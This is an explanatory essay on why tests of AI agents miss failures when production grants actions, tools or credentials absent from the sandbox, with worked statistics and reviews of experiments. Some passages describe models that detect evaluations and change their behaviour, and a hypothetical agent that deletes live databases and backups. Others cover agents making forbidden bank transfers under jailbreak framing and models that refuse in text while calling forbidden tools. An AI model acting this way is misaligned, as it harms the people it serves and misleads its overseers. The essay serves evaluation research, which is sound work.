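# Matching the affordances of evaluation environments to those of production deployments

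## What an agent can do in a test and what it can do in production

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running a command, editing a file or issuing a refund, as well as writing text. Developers usually test an agent in one setting and release it into another, where it may meet different requests and data and be able to take different actions. Matching affordances means giving the agent the same available actions in the test that it will have after release. This takes effort and carries some danger. The argument for it depends on the unsettled claim that many failures of released agents come from actions that did not exist in the test, rather than from requests or data unlike those in the test.

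The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found that pre-deployment evaluations do not always predict real-world behaviour, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The reasons for this are disputed.

### Agents and the places where they run

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model tools. A tool is a function the model can call. The model writes a request, such as a database query, and the scaffolding runs it and returns the result as text for the model's next step. NIST limited its inquiry to agents that affect external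 state, meaning they make persistent changes outside the agent system. A wrong command from such an agent may change something before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm through the people who believe it.

How much a tool can do depends on permissions, the rules by which a computer system accepts or refuses an operation from a particular account. The account proves its standing with a credential, which NIST's glossary entry *credential* defines most generally as evidence of a right to credit or authority. An agent's credential is usually a password or an access token, a long string of characters that a service accepts in place of a login. It is easy to overlook credentials when listing what an agent can do. They are stored in configuration files and often grant more access than the task requires, and a program that can read the file can generally use the credentials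 in it.

Production is the live setting, with real systems, data and people. Staging is a copy of a production system on which a company tests a release before it goes live. The copy may share services or even a database with the original, so a mistake made in staging can also affect production. A sandbox is more restrictive. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes a controlled environment in which software can reach only the resources it is authorised to use. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out office and computing workflows, runs each task in its own container, a sealed package of software and files that behaves like a small separate computer. The agent has no administrator rights inside the container.

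The evaluation environment, the setting in which an agent is tested, is often a sandbox. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two of the reasons: an agent can fail in a replica without doing irreversible harm, and every agent under comparison can face the same task in the same conditions. Evaluators also want to return the environment to a known state between runs, and *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), a framework for assessing agents, lists this among the properties of a good environment. Some evaluators go further and use a tool simulator, a program (often a language model) that invents the reply a real tool would have given, so there is no working system behind the tool. These choices are sensible, but an agent in a harmless, resettable copy cannot do lasting damage, as it could in production.

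Suppose a company has a coding agent that maintains the software behind its online shop. To test it, evaluators give the agent a command line and a database of a few hundred invented customers, which they rebuild after every run. One task is to repair a failed migration, a script that changes the layout of the database's tables. The agent chooses the quickest repair, which is to delete the damaged tables and recreate them. The shop's software works again, the next rebuild restores the invented customers, and the agent scores well. The company then deploys the agent with the same model, instructions and command line, but adds a credential for the shop's hosting provider. This credential gives the agent access to the live database and its backups. The example is hypothetical, but agents have deleted real databases.

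### From Gibson's affordances to those of AI systems

The word "affordance" comes from the psychology of perception. James J. Gibson coined it in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, for what an environment offers an animal, "what it provides or furnishes, either for good or ill". A level, flat, extended, rigid floor affords standing, but the surface of a pond does so only for an animal like a water bug. A ledge affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is different for an adult and a child. An affordance therefore depends on both the animal and its surroundings, and can't be identified by describing only one of them.

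Gibson held that an affordance exists even if no animal has used it yet, though designers later narrowed the word to possibilities that a user readily notices. In Gibson's sense, a credential in an unread file is already one of the things that production affords the coding agent. Gibson also observed that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and that its name does not determine its uses. A command line likewise has many possible uses that its name does not determine.

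Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues introduced the term "affordance" to AI evaluation in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which the evaluation organisation Apollo Research published in November 2023. They work backwards from an AI system's effects on the world to the causes of those effects. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its capabilities, its propensities (tendencies to do one thing rather than another) and the affordances available to it. Capabilities and propensities depend on the internal structure of the trained system, which results from the learning process and the computing power and data used in it. The chain also includes security, the design of training and deployment, and the rules and institutions around them.

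Affordances, in this scheme, are the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. Sharkey and colleagues use them to divide capability in three:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do after using its present affordances to obtain more.

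A language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers on its own can find a calculator if it can browse the web.

The coding agent has the same absolute capabilities in the test and in production, because the model is the same. It knows the command for deleting a backup in both places. In the test, deleting the shop's backups is neither a contextual nor a reachable capability, since the container holds no backups and no path to any. In production, the deletion is a contextual capability if the company has given the agent the hosting credential directly. If the credential is instead in a file the agent can open, the deletion is a reachable capability, because the agent must first read the file and then use the credential. An evaluator who lists only the tools the company meant to provide would find no difference between the two environments.

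Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the usual distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it imperfectly tracks a change in affordances, so any proposal to expand affordances should itself be audited. Their paper is a conceptual framework focused on catastrophic risks, and it contains no count of failures. It also defines affordances very broadly, so that they depend partly on how many people a system interacts with. A narrower definition is easier to use when comparing a test with production: an affordance is something the environment lets an agent do, given its tools, permissions and reachable credentials. The agent's action space is the set of actions it can take there.

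The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 for providers of the most advanced models, also draws this distinction. It lists capabilities and propensities separately from affordances, and the first affordance it lists is access to tools. It also asks providers to evaluate a model under conditions that match its expected use, such as equivalent scaffolding or tool access. This is at least partly a request for matched affordances, made before anyone had settled how much the mismatch matters.

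### Input shift and the forms of affordance mismatch

Input shift is a difference between the requests, data or observations an agent receives in the test and those it receives in production. For example, the shop's real staff write vaguer instructions than the evaluators did. The live tables are larger and have odd names left over from an earlier system, and a migration fails with an error message that didn't appear in any test. These differences could arise even if the agent had the same powers in both places.

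Affordance mismatch is any difference in what the agent can do. A little notation keeps it apart from input shift. Researchers often describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward. Let Aₜ be the set of actions in the test and Aₚ the set in production, with Pₜ and Pₚ the corresponding rules. Then:

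- a missing action is in Aₚ but not in Aₜ;
- an extra action is in Aₜ but not in Aₚ;
- an altered action is in both sets under the same name, but Pₜ(s′ | s, a) differs from Pₚ(s′ | s, a) in some state where the agent could take it.

Input shift changes how often the agent encounters each state, or what it observes there, without changing the sets or the rules. A test's support consists of the situations and actions that have a nonzero probability of occurring in it, so it may include a rare request but never an action that is missing from the test.

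For the coding agent, deleting the backups is a missing action. An extra action might be a reset command that the evaluators installed for convenience and that restores the database in a second. An agent that relies on this command will look more competent in the test than it is in production. *DuMateBench* addresses the same problem, that real settings often lack tools which a test supplies, by withholding some of them so that the agent has to notice the gap and work around it. An extra action will probably result in an unfinished job in production. Missing actions are more worrying for safety, because the agent gains a power that nobody has watched it use.

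Deleting a table is an altered action. The command is the same in both settings, but in the test the next rebuild restores the deleted rows, while in production the shop loses its customer records. Less dramatic alterations are probably far more common. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the differences between idealised and real settings by the elements of a Markov decision process. It describes a "transition gap", in which agents expect each call to succeed at once while real services time out or fail halfway, and an "action gap", in which production replaces a clean set of distinct tools with many overlapping ones. Some of those additional tools would count as missing actions here, although the harm comes from the agent's confusion over which tool to choose and need not involve any new power.

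Whether an action counts as missing from a test or only altered depends on whether actions are identified by name or by effect. The test included an action named table deletion, but it could not cause the permanent loss of customer records, so by effect the production action was missing. Gibson's stone suggests identifying actions by effect. An effect class is a group of actions that change the world in the same way, such as "delete stored data". Affordance coverage is then the share of production's effect classes that a test offers or exercises, with the classes either counted equally or weighted by frequency or severity. The result still depends on how broadly each class is defined, since the disposable database covers "delete stored data" but not "delete data that nobody can restore".

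A changed action can also be hard to distinguish from input shift, because every tool's reply is an observation. A workable rule is that the action has changed if the same command leaves the system behind the tool in a different state, and that the agent has met an input shift if only the reply is unfamiliar.

### The claim, in a weak and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that some failures cannot appear in a test that lacks the action that causes them, which is close to true by definition. The coding agent will not delete a backup in the test, however many times the evaluators run it, because its disposable database has none. But the habit behind the failure can still show up there. An evaluator who noticed how readily the agent dropped tables would have had a warning. Experiments are needed to find out how well a habit seen with one action predicts behaviour with another.

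The strong form of the claim is that such failures outnumber those that input shift causes. This could easily be false, and it is hard to state precisely. Suppose that the agent in production meets the unfamiliar error message, wrongly concludes that the database is corrupt, and uses the hosting credential to wipe the database and its backups before starting again. A familiar message, better judgement by the model, or a narrower credential would each have prevented this. A tally of failures by cause therefore needs a rule for cases with several causes, and different rules will give different tallies. The result also depends on whether one counts failures or weights them by damage, since one lost database may do more harm than a thousand botched refunds.

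The most familiar rival explanation is input shift, meaning that production requests differ from test requests. If input shift is the cause, replaying production requests in the old sandbox should reproduce most of the failures. If the cause is that the sandbox lacks actions available in production, the replay will not reproduce the failures, but they should appear when the evaluator adds those actions without changing the requests.

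An agent can make ordinary errors even when the test and production environments offer the same affordances. *ACCORD* (2026), a study of how language agents gather information before they act, gives the example of an agent asked to delete a payment card across several applications. The agent deletes the card in one, assumes that no other application stores it, and never inspects the rest, although it has the actions it needs to do so. A test with the same affordances as production would reveal this failure, but so would many less closely matched tests, and the remedy is a better model or better scaffolding.

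Another explanation is that the coding agent had a permission nobody should have granted, since a program for repairing table layouts held a credential for the backups. Security engineers call the relevant rule least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* separates excessive affordances that someone grants on purpose, which an audit of the deployment plan should catch, from those that arise by accident, which are a matter for a security audit. The permissions explanation is compatible with the weak claim, and the disagreement is over the remedy. The shop can close the mismatch by adding backups to the test or by removing the credential in production, and the second is cheaper and safer. Removing the credential wouldn't work for an agent whose job is to manage backups, because that agent needs it.

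According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell an evaluation from a deployment and change their behaviour to suit. An unrealistic set of tools might be one of the clues, in which case the mismatch would affect how the model behaves in the test as well as what it is able to do.

Several kinds of evidence help compare what agents can do in tests and in production, each with different weaknesses. Theory can establish whether statistical corrections for a change in inputs also work when an action is missing, but not how often actions are missing. Experiments that change an agent's tools while keeping the task fixed come closest to isolating a cause, though in settings the experimenters built. Robotics researchers can run the same control program in a simulator and on a physical machine, a rare kind of comparison, but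 most of what changes is the effect of an action rather than its availability. Comparing forecasts made before release with production traffic measures a test's total error without separating the causes. Surveys comparing deployed agents' tools with those in benchmarks can show how wide the gap is, but not whether it harms anyone. Incident reports describe real harm, often in useful detail, but people write them because something went badly wrong, and they seldom record what the agent could do in testing.

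## Why a missing action is harder to correct for than a change in inputs

An evaluator who knows how production requests differ from test requests can often correct the test score by giving some test runs more weight than others. This does not work for a missing action, because no test run includes that action.

### The gap between two scores

The decision process in the previous section is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Including the history in the state always makes this true. To describe a test, we add a starting distribution and a policy. The starting distribution μ(s₀) is the probability that a run, or episode, begins in state s₀. For the shop's coding agent, s₀ includes the request and the condition of the database. The policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An episode's score is the sum of its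 rewards. In the simplest scheme, a successful episode scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, so the average score is the success rate.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* defines the gap for a given policy as

G(π) = ψₜ(π) − ψₚ(π),

where ψₜ and ψₚ are the same measure of performance in the test and in production. If the coding agent completes 98.2% of its jobs in the test and 95.8% in production, G is 2.4 percentage points.

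The paper attributes G to four gaps. The two described earlier are the action gap, which includes missing actions, and the transition gap, which includes deletions that are permanent only in production. The other two are an observation gap, when production text is messier than test text or in another language, and a reward gap, when the test ignores something that matters in production, such as the price of a call.

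The four parts are a way of sorting causes, and they don't add up to G. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) disturbed one element at a time in 199 single-turn tool-calling tasks, testing 21 mostly small models. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and distractor tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. An error message in reply to the first tool call lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about the tools' cost or speed by about 40. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 71 on the undisturbed tasks, but its four drops sum to 81 points. The size of each drop also depends on how severe the disturbance was, since every run in the transition group included an error.

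Zhou and colleagues classify the misleading cost information under reward, but the agent reads it as text in the tool descriptions. If it were classified under observation instead, input shift would be the largest cause in their data. Their action disturbances only add confusing alternatives to the correct tool, so they don't measure the effect of letting the agent do something new.

### Reweighting a test to match production

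Suppose the coding agent receives two types of request, and the evaluators know how often each occurs in both settings.

| Request type | Share of test | Share of production | Failure rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1% | 0.25 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 5% | 4 |

Let pₜ(x) and pₚ(x) be the shares of request type x in the test and in production, and f(x) the probability that the agent fails on it. The production failure rate is the sum of pₚ(x) f(x) over all types. Multiplying and dividing each term by pₜ(x) changes nothing, so

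Fₚ = Σ pₜ(x) · [pₚ(x) / pₜ(x)] · f(x).

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(x). The formula is now an average over the test's own mix of requests, so we can estimate it from test runs by adding up w(x) for each failure and dividing by the total number of runs.

In 1,000 test runs, the evaluators would expect 8 failures among the 800 runs of type A and 10 among the 200 of type B, a raw failure rate of 1.8%. They can calculate the true production rate of 4.2% without running the agent in production. They weight each type A failure by 0.25 and each type B failure by 4, which gives 8 × 0.25 + 10 × 4 = 42 failures per 1,000 runs.

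*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) sets out the two conditions for this method. First, a given input must lead to each outcome with the same probability in both settings. Second, every input that occurs in production must have a nonzero probability of occurring in the test. This is called the support condition, and where it fails, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero.

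Large weights make the estimate less precise even when the support condition holds. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. The usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 308 here, less than a third of the 1,000 runs. If the test had included only one run of type B, that run would have a weight of 800, and the estimate would be about 80% if it failed and 0.2% if it succeeded.

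Evaluators of language models already use or recommend such corrections. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new coding benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one. It assumes that, for a fixed model and metric, expected performance depends only on the mix of prompts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing benchmark scores weighted by the mix of tasks in a few standard deployment environments.

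An input shift can also violate the support condition. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example that can be pictured as a map. A point's correct label depends on whether it lies in the north or the south, but all the test points lie in the north-west or the south-east. A program that labels by north and south and another that labels by west and east both score perfectly on the test. In production, every point lies in the north-east or the south-west, so the first program is always right and the second always wrong. No reweighting of the test points could have distinguished the two programs, and Johansson and colleagues say that the production error can't be consistently estimated without further assumptions.

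So a missing action always violates the support condition, while an input shift may not. Unsupported inputs are also usually easier to fix, by collecting a few north-eastern points or writing a few prompts of the neglected kind.

### What 2% of unseen episodes does to the estimate

The same weighting can be written for a whole episode. Its probability is that of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the agent's action and the probability of the state that follows. Dividing the production probability by the test probability gives

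w = [μₚ(s₀) / μₜ(s₀)] × Π [πₚ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / πₜ(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × Π [Pₚ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) / Pₜ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)],

where Π means a product over all the steps, and πₜ and πₚ describe the same agent choosing from the actions in each setting. A change in the mix of requests affects the first ratio. If the agent has the same options and responds to them in the same way, the second product is 1. For an episode that uses a missing action, πₜ is zero at that step and the weight is undefined.

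Altered actions affect the last product. Reweighting can correct for them if every effect an action has in production also occurs sometimes in the test. For example, a service might time out in 1% of test calls and 5% of production calls. Permanent loss of customer records never occurs in a database that the evaluators rebuild after every run, so reweighting can't correct for that alteration, just as it can't correct for a missing action.

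Suppose that 2% of production episodes use the hosting credential, which the test lacked. If the other 98% still fail at the corrected rate of 4.2%, they contribute about 4.1 percentage points (0.98 × 4.2%) to the production failure rate. The remaining 2% might all succeed or all fail, so that rate lies between about 4.1% and 6.1%, and the test gives no reason to favor either end. More runs of the same test would make the 4.2% estimate more precise, but the range would still be about two points wide.

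The width is the share of unseen episodes multiplied by the range of harm that one episode can do. It is only two percentage points for a failure rate, which counts every failure equally, but it can be much larger when some failures do more harm than others. Suppose an ordinary failed job costs the shop $100 and losing its backups costs $1 million. In 1,000 production episodes, the ordinary failures would cost about $4,100, and the 20 episodes with the credential could cost anything from nothing to $20 million.

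Even this interval holds only if the new action leaves everything else unchanged. The agent might use the credential mainly on jobs it would otherwise have failed. If all of the 2% were such jobs, only 2.2% of episodes would still fail without the credential, and the total would lie between 2.2% and 4.2%. An evaluator who doesn't know which jobs the agent will use the credential on has to accept a range from 2.2% to 6.2%.

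The credential could also affect episodes where the agent never uses it. An agent that knows it can restore a backup may be less careful with its repairs. If the failure rate on type B requests rose from 5% to 8% for this reason, the ordinary episodes alone would contribute about 6.5%, which is outside the original interval.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states these requirements formally. "Invariance" means that whatever a change leaves in place keeps behaving as before, and "no anticipation" means that the agent doesn't react to the change before it takes effect. Zhao and colleagues wanted to predict what would happen if a company installed a gate, a program that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try something else. Their logs came from an agent whose commands had never been refused. The logs therefore lacked a situation, a refused command, rather than an action,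 but the bounds work the same way.

Zhao and colleagues used 7,200 logged sandbox episodes to bound the share of harmful episodes between 0.244 and 0.345 for one gate and between 0.100 and 0.451 for a stricter one. Live runs gave 0.288 and 0.165, both within those intervals. But both intervals also included the declared limit of 0.25, so the logs couldn't settle whether harm would stay below it. The second interval is much wider because the stricter gate would have intervened in 41% of the logged episodes, compared with 14% for the first. In another trial, the researchers told the agent about the gate in its prompt. The agent then abandoned more tasks than predicted from the logs, which violated the no-anticipation assumption.

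### Blind spots in logged data

Off-policy evaluation is the practice of estimating how well one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. An online shop might use last year's recommendations and purchases to estimate how a new recommendation system would do. The standard estimator is the weighting formula again, applied to actions:

R̂ = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ,

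where π is the new policy, π₀ the old one that produced the logs, xᵢ the context (such as a customer's profile) and rᵢ the reward. It is correct on average if π₀ sometimes took every action that π might take in the same context.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out what happens when it did not. Let U(x) be the actions that the old policy never took in context x, and δ(x, a) the average reward that action a would earn there. The estimator's bias, or average error, is

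−E[ Σ π(a | x) δ(x, a) ], summed over the actions in U(x).

The formula leaves out the reward of every unsupported action, which is equivalent to setting that reward to zero. This is pessimistic if good outcomes have positive rewards, but if rewards range from −1 for a disaster to 0 for no harm, zero is the best possible score, and the formula treats every unsupported action as perfectly safe. Evaluators make the same assumption about deleting backups if they test in an environment without backups and report the failure rate as the production rate.

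More data doesn't remove this bias. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a choice between a good policy with an average reward of −0.1 and a bad one with −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, a learning procedure that relies on the estimator may choose the bad policy even with an infinite log.

They also observe that the unsupported actions are often the bad ones, because a company avoids trying bad actions on its users. Something similar probably happens with sandboxes. Evaluators leave out live payments or production backups because mistakes with them would be serious, so the missing actions are probably more dangerous than the actions in the test.

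Sachdeva and colleagues compared several remedies on image-classification and credit-card data. Forbidding unsupported actions removes the bias but performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. For the shop, this remedy would mean removing the hosting credential, which doesn't help if the agent needs it.

Another remedy is to guess the missing outcomes. Assuming the worst is safe but crude, and means reporting the 6.1% end of the interval. Predicting the missing rewards with a statistical model worked well when the model was good, but much worse when the researchers withheld some of its input data. The method has no built-in protection against such errors. A tool simulator's replies are also guesses of this kind.

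Sachdeva and colleagues preferred to let a policy use unsupported actions up to a fixed share of the time. In the shop's case, a technical limit on how often the agent can use the credential would cap the width of the interval, no matter what the agent used the credential for. But the limit would offer little protection against an action that can destroy the company in one use.

Their setting is simpler than an agent's, because each case involves one decision and the log records how probable it was. The weight for a whole episode is the product of the weights for its actions. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 actions, that product is about 9,100. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, left whole-episode weighting out of their 1,000-step experiments because its variance grows exponentially.

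Deshmukh and colleagues train a policy so that its behaviour in a cheap assessment environment predicts how well it will do in deployment. They require the actions available in the assessment to be a subset of those in deployment (Aₜ ⊆ Aₚ). This rules out extra actions but allows any number of missing ones. The shop's sandbox meets the requirement, and so would an assessment in which the agent could only read files. Ruling out missing actions would require the converse, Aₚ ⊆ Aₜ.

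In one experiment, the agent has the same actions in evaluation and deployment, but their effects differ. The agent crosses an area with obstacles in deployment, while in evaluation it crosses an open field and takes steps twice as long. A predictor that learned alongside the agent had an average error of 1.65, compared with 1.97 for the best standard method applied to the same policy. So a moderate change in the effects of actions doesn't necessarily ruin a prediction. But the predictor learned from the outcomes of deployment episodes, which an evaluator doesn't have before release.

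### Certifying what the test cannot reach

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from a safety test: a sample large enough to detect the differences that matter, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the inputs tested. The coding agent's evaluators could meet the first two by replaying thousands of real production requests in the right proportions, but the sandbox would still contain no backups.

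More testing helps if the dangerous situation is merely rare. If one test episode reaches it with probability ε, then n independent episodes all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives that an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε episodes to push the chance of missing it below η. For a situation that arises once in 1,000 episodes, 95% confidence of seeing it at least once takes about 3,000 episodes. If it arises once in a million, that rises to about 3 million, and if its probability is zero, no number of episodes is enough.

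Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate the harm. Let δ be the share of production cases in which the dangerous condition holds and L the difference it makes to the average loss. After m test samples, the worst-case expected error of any estimate is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. With δ at 2%, L at 1 and ε at zero, this bound is half a percentage point however large m is. Srivastava's examples are inputs, such as snow for a self-driving car tested almost entirely in clear weather. The limits apply to rare situations of any kind, and a missing action differs only in guaranteeing that ε is zero.

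*Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) considers an auditor who watches an agent in a fixed test and must decide whether its risk in deployment is below a limit r. A history is everything that has happened in an episode so far. The paper considers the case where some histories that occur in deployment can't occur in the test, and nothing the auditor knows about the agent restricts how it behaves in them.

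The argument compares an agent that is safe everywhere with one that behaves identically in every history the test can reach but does harm in the others. In the shop's case, both agents repair tables in the same way until a hosting credential appears, and then one leaves the backups alone while the other deletes them. Their test transcripts follow the same probability distribution, so any rule based only on those transcripts must certify both agents with equal probability. A rule that rarely certifies the dangerous agent must therefore rarely certify the safe one too.

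Liu shows that if the bad histories are rare but reachable, occurring with probability ε per episode, the number of episodes needed to detect them reliably grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. This agrees with Srivastava's calculation.

To turn test results into a certificate, the auditor needs an assumption linking the histories in the test to those in deployment, which Liu calls a bridge assumption. One option is to expand the test's support, which for the shop means adding disposable backups and a credential that can delete them to the sandbox. Another is to restrict the agent structurally, such as by blocking it from issuing deletion commands to the hosting provider. Liu also allows trusted evidence that doesn't come from behaviour, and a review of the credential's actual permissions might qualify. Without such a link, behavioural tests are still useful for finding bugs and estimating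 risk within the conditions they cover.

These are worst-case results, and the second agent in the proof is unusual in that it behaves impeccably until an untested action becomes available, then does harm. Someone could train a model to do this, and a model that recognises tests might behave similarly without such training. More often, one would expect an agent's habits to carry over to some extent, but this is itself a bridge assumption.

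### Is a missing tool just another unfamiliar input?

A serious objection to distinguishing actions from inputs is that a language model receives its tools as text, so a missing tool is just a prompt that the test never used. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Define tools*, the company's interface builds a special system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) from the tool definitions. In the agent traffic described in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), every session begins with the same tool definitions, which take up about 17,000 tokens, or word fragments. Zhou and colleagues include the list of tools in the agent's observation. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* counts the tools' descriptions as observations and the tools themselves as the action space, so adding one tool changes both.

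The objection is correct about the agent's choices, and evaluators can use this. They can describe a backup-deletion tool in the test prompt, with no working tool behind it, and see whether the agent calls it. This is enough to reveal a failure that consists of a single bad call, but if the failure develops over several steps, something has to supply the tool's reply before the agent can continue.

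Describing a missing action as input shift doesn't make it any easier to correct for, however. A prompt with zero probability in the test puts a zero in the denominator of its weight, just as a missing action does, so this is a kind of input shift that reweighting cannot correct.

The objection also works only for actions that the prompt lists. The coding agent's command line has the same description in the sandbox and in production, but what it can reach depends on network rules and on credentials in files. A credential arguably becomes an input when the agent opens the file, but the effect of a command is still not an input. Suppose the evaluators replay the exact text of a production episode in the sandbox, credential included, and block the connection to the hosting provider. The agent may well issue the same deletion command, but the shop's records survive. The probability of harm f(x)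 therefore differs between the two settings even though the input is the same. Reweighting requires the same input to lead to the same outcomes, so it fails on this condition as well as on support. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* assumes that the prompts determine expected performance, which is reasonable when a fixed set of checks grades a coding exercise but doesn't hold here.

There is also a practical difference, because monitoring inputs might not reveal a new tool. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* compares test and production workloads by the lengths of their inputs and outputs, which makes sense for checking a computing platform. But a 200-token description of a new tool would hardly change the length of a prompt that already contains 17,000 tokens of tool descriptions.

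This mathematics does not determine how often production episodes use actions that were missing from the tests. The 2% in the example was an assumption. At 0.01%, the failure rate would lie between 4.20% and 4.21%, and the change in the mix of requests, which raised it from 1.8% to 4.2%, would matter far more than the missing action. The missing action could still matter more in terms of cost. In 10,000 jobs, 420 ordinary failures at $100 each cost the shop $42,000, while one deleted set of backups costs it $1 million.

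## Experiments that change an agent's tools and hold the task fixed

The most direct test of the claim is to give an agent the same task with different tools and compare the results. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Removing a tool limits the harm an agent can do and may also change how it behaves, so the difficulty is in separating the two effects.

### A bank transfer tool with a $1,000 limit

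*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an experiment in a simulated bank. The bank's rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment into smaller ones to get around the limit. Each model received the same requests and rules in three configurations. In the first, it could only write text. In the second, the "Soft World", it also had a tool for making transfers and another for writing to a log, and forbidden transfers went through. In the third, the "Hard World", it had the same tools, but the software blocked forbidden transfers.

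There were 50 requests of each of five kinds: plain requests, and requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required some arithmetic first, claimed administrative authority, or described an emergency. Each of the two models received all 250 requests in each of three configurations, for a total of 1,500 runs. The table shows the share of runs in which a model broke the rules, either by attempting a forbidden transfer or, in the last column, by giving advice that violated the policy.

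| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | none reported |
| Internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | none reported |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama gave no forbidden advice in the text-only runs. Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is "a primary driver of safety misalignment".

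The experiment supports a weaker claim. A model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, as the paper acknowledges, so part of the rise from 0% to 85% follows by definition. It is fairer to compare forbidden advice with forbidden transfers, but the abstract overstates that contrast. It reports "perfect compliance" in text for both models, although Mistral broke the policy in up to 18% of text-only runs. On emergency requests, Mistral's violation rate was 18% both with and without tools.

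Most of the other rows still show a large increase, but refusing is easy for a model that cannot act. A better control would have asked the text-only model to write the transfer order for a clerk to execute, so that both arms produced the same kind of output.

The wording of the request mattered about as much as the tools. With the transfer tool available throughout, Mistral's rate rose from 0% on plain requests to 76% when the request described an internal adjustment, while Llama's fell from 63% on plain requests to 12% in emergencies.

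Another of the paper's findings is probably an arithmetical slip. Yu and colleagues report that, on the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted violations 82% of the time in the Hard World and completed them 41% of the time in the Soft World. They attribute the difference to enforcement, but the Soft World enforces nothing. The sample size for this comparison is 100, presumably the 50 requests run in both worlds. If the same 41 requests led to a violation in each world, there would be 82 violations in 100 runs, 41 of which went through, and the rate in each world would be 41 out of 50, or 82%. One would expect equal rates, because the researchers set both models to always pick their most probable output and say that the models saw the same information in both worlds.

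The models are also old. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and the study covers only one kind of task.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested newer models in February 2026. They avoided the problem of the text-only arm by comparing two outputs of the same run. The model had tools in every run, and the researchers recorded whether its final message refused the request and whether it had called a forbidden tool. They count a run as a "GAP" when both happened and the message revealed no personal data.

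The benchmark covers six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computing infrastructure. In each, the model had four or five mock tools and received seven improper requests, most of them jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the end of the system prompt. The neutral version added nothing, the safety version told the model to check that each action was authorised, and the third encouraged it to call tools proactively. The table shows the percentage of runs without any forbidden call.

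| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Models that refused in text had often made a forbidden call in the same run. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call was 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for most of the other models. The safety prompt lowered the range to between 1% and 31%, but 219 runs across the six models still contained both a refusal and a forbidden call. This combination stayed below 10% of all runs for every model except GPT-5.2, mainly because the others seldom refused in text after making a forbidden call.

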